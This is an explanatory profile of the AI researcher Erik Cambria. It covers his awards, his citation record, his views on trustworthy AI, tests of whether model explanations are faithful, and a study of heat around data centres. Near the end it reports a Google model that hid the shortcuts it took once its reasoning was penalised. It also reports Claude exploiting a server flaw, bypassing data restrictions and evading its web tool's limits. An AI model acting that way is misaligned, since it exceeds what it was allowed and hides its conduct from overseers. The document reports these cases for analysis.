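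The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society has given the early career award since 2010 to one person a year under the age of 40, according to PolyU's *2025 IEEE Computational Intelligence Society (CIS) Outstanding Early Career Award*. The University of Notre Dame's *chawla to receive ieee cis early career award*, a notice about an earlier winner, lists theory, inventions, technical developments and new products as ways to qualify.

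The biographies on DeepAI and the Brain Sciences website date Cambria's award to 2019, but OpenGov Asia mentioned it in August 2018. This is probably because the society names winners the year before it presents the award. Cremin (2024) reported the 2025 winner in July 2024, in *SUSTech's Ran CHENG receives IEEE Outstanding Early Career Award*, and the award was presented at a conference in June 2025. On the same schedule, Cambria would have known by the summer of 2018 that he had won the 2019 award. One Nanyang Technological University biography omits "Early" and calls it the "IEEE Outstanding Career Award", which makes it sound like an award for a whole career.

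In January 2022, NTU announced that Cambria had become an IEEE Fellow "for contributions to affective computing and sentiment analysis", the field in which he built SenticNet. Fellow is the IEEE's highest grade of membership, and its board of directors confers it for an outstanding record. The number of new fellows each year cannot exceed 0.1% of voting members. The IEEE has a little over 400,000 members in total, so the limit is roughly 400 people a year. This honour is probably the strongest evidence of Cambria's standing among engineers, because the IEEE judged his work as a whole.

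He also shared the outstanding paper award of IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2023) with Md Shad Akhtar and Asif Ekbal for *How Intense Are You?*, which combined several models to predict the kind and strength of an emotion or opinion. Cambria has been an associate editor of that magazine too. The Rhode Island notice also lists a Temasek Research Fellowship and Emerald Citations of Excellence, without dates.

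The Forbes mention is press coverage. In November 2018 the magazine named five people building the AI future, choosing researchers with a more ethical and hopeful vision of it, according to Simon Fraser University's *Forbes names computing science professor one of five people* (2018). The Canadian university's notice is about another of the five, the roboticist Angelica Lim. Cambria's own biographies list him among the five.

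### What the Highly Cited list measures

Clarivate, a data company, selects its Highly Cited Researchers mainly by counting citations. Retraction Watch, a news site on withdrawn research, explains the procedure in *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025). Clarivate starts with articles and reviews from the past 11 years that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. It leaves out retracted papers and those with more than 30 authors. It then draws up a preliminary list of authors and removes people whose records show problems such as excessive self-citation, group citation or an implausible number of papers.

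According to NTU, Cambria appeared in the computer science category in 2022 and 2023. NTU had 36 researchers on the list in 2024 (NTU, 2024) and 33 in 2025 (NTU, 2025), but each announcement names only a few of them. Cambria is not among those named, so it is unclear whether he was on the full lists.

A place on the list is not permanent. Clarivate reports in *Celebrating excellence, elevating integrity standards* that about 70% of the researchers on the 2023 list kept their place in 2024, and only 60% of the 2024 group did so in 2025. It published a new list of 6,802 people on 18 November 2026, as Wang Xiaoxia and Wan Zhihong (2026) reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The Sentic Team writes on its page that Cambria "is ranked" on the list, but an entry from 2022 or 2023 does not show that he is still on it.

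The page also calls it a list of the "World's Top 1% Scientists", but the 1% refers to papers. Clarivate estimates that only about one scientist in 1,000 is included, so the phrase understates how selective the list is.

A bigger problem is that people can manipulate citations. Clarivate says in *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list* that it excluded about 300 candidates in 2021 and about 2,000 in 2024, and Retraction Watch puts the number at 2,400 in 2025. Clarivate stresses that absence from the list does not necessarily signal a concern about integrity, since a researcher's citations may come from too narrow a network. Cambria passed the checks in both years for which NTU confirms his place on the list, although Clarivate applied them less systematically then than now.

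Even honest citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a body of work, not whether the work is right. A paper gains a citation when someone builds on it, disputes it or lists it as background. Co-authors can all count the same paper, however they divided the work. The restriction to articles and reviews also matters, because computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences. MELD and several SenticNet releases appeared as conference papers, so they probably did little to put Cambria on the list.

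## Public views on explainable and trustworthy AI

In two 2018 interviews, Cambria explained why he thought deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was not enough. He told Fintech News Singapore that people had come to treat deep learning as all of AI, when it was only one kind. His team followed the principle that "old school is still cool" and was building a hybrid of neural networks and older symbolic methods.

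### Three complaints and an answer on risk

Cambria told OpenGov Asia that the main problems of machine learning are dependency, consistency and transparency. A learning system depends on large amounts of training data and on the domain they come from. Small changes to the model can produce different results. Nobody can see why the system makes a decision. Cambria admitted that this lack of transparency also makes the method powerful, because researchers can feed it data they don't understand themselves.

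The complaint about dependency holds up least well today. Language models still need enormous amounts of text to train, but a user can then give them a new task in one sentence. In the SenticNet 8 tests, Cambria's own system needed labelled tweets to learn from, while ChatGPT did not.

Cambria illustrated transparency with an example from hiring. A company trains a neural network on good and bad CVs and uses it to judge new ones. The network may treat being a man, or belonging to a certain race, as a sign of a good candidate, and he said that "we'll never know" how it decided. This is too strong, because the company could submit the same CV twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results. The test would reveal the bias, though not how the network produces it.

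Asked whether AI would take jobs, Cambria replied that researchers were "light-years away" from a machine as intelligent as the least intelligent human. He said the only things to worry about were ethics, as in the hiring example, and goal prioritisation. He thought it unlikely that an AI would suddenly decide to erase humanity, but thought it could do so by mistake while pursuing another goal, just as builders kill ants without intending to. The two parts of this answer are consistent only if a machine can have great power and very little common sense. He gave no probability or date for either.

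### The seven pillars

Five years later, in *Seven Pillars for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cambria set out a fuller programme with Rui Mao and the philosopher Melvin Chen of NTU, Zhaoxia Wang of Singapore Management University and Seng-Beng Ho of the research agency A*STAR. They criticise AI research for turning from emulating human intelligence to mimicking intelligent behaviour. Engineers once chose which features of the data a network should use, but deep networks select them automatically. They call for an "Anti-Copernican revolution" that puts people back at the centre, with systems whose reasoning steps people can read and edit.

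The seven pillars are:

1. **Multidisciplinarity:** use linguistics, psychology, ethics and other fields as well as mathematics.
2. **Task decomposition:** solve the parts of a problem separately. The team counts 15 parts in sentiment analysis.
3. **Parallel analogy:** represent the same problem in several ways, so that a system can switch when one fails.
4. **Symbol grounding:** connect words to the things they stand for. SenticNet is one of the paper's examples of a neurosymbolic approach to this.
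5. **Similarity measure:** compare concepts in ways that take account of how the data are distributed.
6. **Intention awareness:** work out what users are doing and why.
7. **Trustworthiness:** build systems that people can rely on to work as intended and avoid harm.

Intention awareness expands on the answer about the ants. The team wants AI to apply theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else believes and wants. Where that is impossible, a system should at least build a profile of the user's personality. It should also have a general model of human beliefs, desires and intentions, to prevent accidents such as wiping out humanity to solve climate change. A system given only an emissions target might count a smaller population as progress, because it would need a model of why people want a stable climate to recognize that this defeats the purpose.

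This would help with a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but it would not be enough for one that understands what people want and does something else. Such a system must also give weight to people's intentions, and the paper doesn't explain how to make it do so.

### Trust as a relation between five things

The paper starts from a simpler theory, in which one party trusts another if it considers good performance probable enough. The team argues that trust involves more than passing a threshold, and defines trustworthiness as a relation:

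*R*(*A*, *B*, *φ*, *ψ*, *G*)

In the hiring example, the truster *A* is a recruiter and the trustee *B* is a program that screens CVs. The action *φ* is ranking the applicants, and the goal *G* is to hire the best-qualified person. The attribute *ψ* is a quality that matters for the goal, such as interpretability, which here means that the recruiter can see which parts of a CV affect the ranking. If a second program ranks applicants equally well but isn't interpretable, the recruiter has some reason to trust the first one more. Other considerations, such as cost or privacy, could outweigh this reason.

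The definition has a gap because *A* judges whether *ψ* is present. A program that invents convincing reasons could therefore win the recruiter's trust without deserving it. Cambria and colleagues partly address this in their conclusion, where they distinguish plausibility (how acceptable an explanation seems to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's decision). They add that a confidence score is pointless if it comes from the wrong parameters. This warning also applies to SenticNet's confidence scores.

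### Can a model learn meaning from text?

The team's argument against trusting language models comes largely from a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. It treats meaning as a set of pairs:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Understanding a sentence means getting from its words to what the speaker intends to communicate. "It's cold in here", for example, might be a request to close the window. Cambria and colleagues argue that language models cannot learn meaning because they learn from expressions alone, while meaning also involves a reality outside language. They conclude that people must supervise the models and correct them in critical tasks.

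Both premises are open to dispute. Text contains many traces of intention. If the next line is "Sorry, I'll shut it", for example, a model has evidence of what the speaker wanted. Bender and Koller's supporters can answer that this is only more text. The first premise has weakened since 2023 because many models now also learn from images. But even if the argument fails, supervision is still justified, because a system that makes serious mistakes needs checking whether or not it understands anything.

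Besides human oversight, the paper calls for regular audits of algorithms and for regulations that governments enforce. It warns that badly engineered AI could end up like plastic, a useful invention that now threatens our existence. The paper doesn't name a particular law or regulator, or propose a pause in development.

### The 2018 estimate and the mathematics of 2026

AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results count heavily against Cambria's "light-years away" remark, although they don't strictly refute it because he gave no date. They count even more clearly against another remark in the Fintech News Singapore interview, that machine learning alone is useful only for a "good guess" based on past experience, because no past example contained these proofs.

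Cambria could reply that a machine can perform well without understanding, and can prove a theorem while lacking a child's common sense. In 2018 he gave the example that people know not to jump out of a window even if they have never tried it. He could also point out that symbolic software checked such proofs, accepting them only if each step followed from explicit rules, so the results combine neural networks with the kind of logic he has long defended. However, the neural models found the arguments, and the software only confirmed them. No such checker exists for sarcasm or hiring decisions, where people may disagree about the right answer.

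The reply about understanding is harder to reconcile with his recent work. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* that AI is removing humans from the top of the scale of intelligence, much as Copernicus removed them from the centre of the universe. The six authors include Amir Hussain, Cambria's doctoral supervisor, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Cambria wrote the original draft, so the paper is better evidence of his views than most of his joint work.

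The paper describes two defensive reactions to AI. One is to treat it as a mere tool and insist that "real" understanding remains untouched, which is close to the reply above. The other is to imagine AI as a rival super-agent. Cambria's worry about the ants doesn't clearly belong to the second, since it concerns accidents rather than rivalry. The paper says that AI can already outperform humans in many specific areas, but avoids claiming that it is superior in general. It also leaves open whether people and AI will be able to work together in the much longer term.

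Cambria was now announcing a Copernican revolution, three years after he had wanted to reverse one. The two positions are compatible if people can stay in charge of systems that outperform them, and the newer paper still calls for audits and regulatory oversight. It also adds a measurable concern about how often people defer to an AI when they should not. But its view of intelligence is a real change from 2018. Cambria has since presented that view to researchers in a SciSpace webinar, *AI and Cognitive Decentering*, which recasts AI as a "cognitive collaborator" for scientists.

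One of the paper's examples compares the idea that all cats are male and all dogs female with the reverse. According to the paper, most men in Western culture find it less absurd that all cats are female and all dogs male, because their brains represent "dog" more like "man" and "cat" more like "woman". Logic cannot settle which idea is less absurd, but a neural network can make the same intuitive choice, which the paper presents as a strength. However, similar associations could lead a network to prefer men for a job, which was Cambria's complaint in 2018.

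### Do models give their real reasons?

Language models can now explain their decisions in fluent prose, and Cambria and his co-authors have studied whether those explanations should be believed. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues judged them on robustness and usefulness as well as faithfulness.

Later that year, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a test that looks inside the model. In one of their examples, the model reads that two girls are in a room with blue curtains and must decide whether the curtains are red. The test then has four steps:

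1. Run the model on the original text and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes for each word at each layer.
2. Change "blue" to "red", which should reverse the answer, and run it again.
3. Repeat the second run many times, each time restoring one activation from the first. The more this raises the probability of the original output, the more that activation matters.
4. Do this for both the answer and the explanation, and compare the results.

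The third step fills a table of effects, *C*ₐ for the answer and *C*ₑ for the explanation. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

Causal Faithfulness = cos(*C*ₐ, *C*ₑ)

A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations in the same proportions. The team tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2 on three sets of questions, with 100 samples for each. Models trained to follow instructions usually scored higher than those without this training. On a test of common-sense questions, the medium-sized model scored 0.39 with the training and 0.18 without it. The largest instruction-trained model scored 0.51 at spotting statements that make no sense.

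These scores don't mean that about half of an explanation is true, and a high score would not prove that an explanation gives the real reason for a decision. For example, a model might reject an applicant because the CV mentions a women's chess club, but give a lack of experience as the reason. The decision and the explanation could both depend on the same words, so the test might rate the explanation as faithful.

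A method from outside Cambria's group comes closer to the hiring problem. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) used a second language model to change one concept in a question at a time, then estimated how much each concept influenced the first model's answer. Comparing these estimates with the model's stated reasons revealed cases where the explanation hid the influence of social bias.

Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly but took more without mentioning them. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

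Cambria was therefore right that an opaque system is hard to trust, and fluent explanations have not solved that problem. The Google case also complicates the pillars paper's requirement that people be able to read and edit a system's reasoning. Readable reasoning helps only if it is faithful, and pressure to make it look better can make it less faithful.

### Harm in pursuit of another goal

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also gives some support to Cambria's worry about goals, though on a far smaller scale than he described. It reports cases in which Claude took actions nobody had intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of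 its own web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

As in the ants example, the trouble came from pursuing a task, not from hostility. But these cases don't show that a model could cause a catastrophe, or that better intention awareness would have prevented the trouble. More common sense might help if Claude failed to recognise that people wanted the restrictions respected, but if it recognised this and carried on, the problem lies in its priorities.

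Anthropic already had some of the human oversight that Cambria recommends. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Software monitors the model constantly and people step in when it raises an alarm, which is more practical than asking someone to read everything the model does.

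### Energy and the heat of data centres

Cambria's recent papers also deal with the physical demands of AI. *Intelligence is Physical* (Chen, Cambria and colleagues, 2025) argues that intelligence arises from interactions of energy, matter and information and is not purely formal or symbolic. A theory of intelligence should therefore include the energy that computation uses. This extends the pillar of symbol grounding, which already held that a computer cannot fully understand "apple" without seeing, tasting and smelling one. It also implies a limit to symbolic AI, since adding rules and definitions would not give a system a body.

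In May 2025, a student asked Cambria how data centres affect the climate, after a talk in which he said that AI systems "must serve people". NTU's *CCDS Connect 2025* (2025) records the question but not his answer. In March 2026, he was the third of 12 authors on a study of data centres' effect on the climate, led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge.

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, combined NASA satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024 with the locations of data centres. They kept 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas, to avoid heat from other sources, and had about 6,700 data points after removing faulty ones. For each site, they compared the surface temperature in the month the centre opened, *T*₀, with the average of the previous five years:

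rise = *T*₀ − (*T*₋₁ + *T*₋₂ + … + *T*₋₆₀) / 60

The average rise was 2.07°C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. The team found an average rise of at least 1°C up to 4.5 km away and some warming up to 10 km away. About 343 million people live within 10 km, so many of them would experience much less than 2°C. The satellites measure ground temperature, which can differ considerably from air temperature.

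Critics doubt that computing causes the warming. David Smeulders, an energy researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, considers the study scientifically robust, according to IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026). But he notes that large buildings replace vegetation, which warms the land whatever happens inside them. *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the same objection from other researchers. The formula cannot separate the effect of computing from that of the building, because it compares each site only with its own past. Comparing data centers with new warehouses of similar size would be a better test.

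The timing is puzzling under either explanation. Builders clear the land well before a data centre opens, and operators usually add servers gradually, yet the full 2°C of warming appears in the opening month. It is also odd that no site cooled, since ordinary weather variation should have lowered the temperature at a few. The study gives good reason to investigate local warming near data centres, but its 2°C figure is not yet a reliable estimate of the heat that AI adds.
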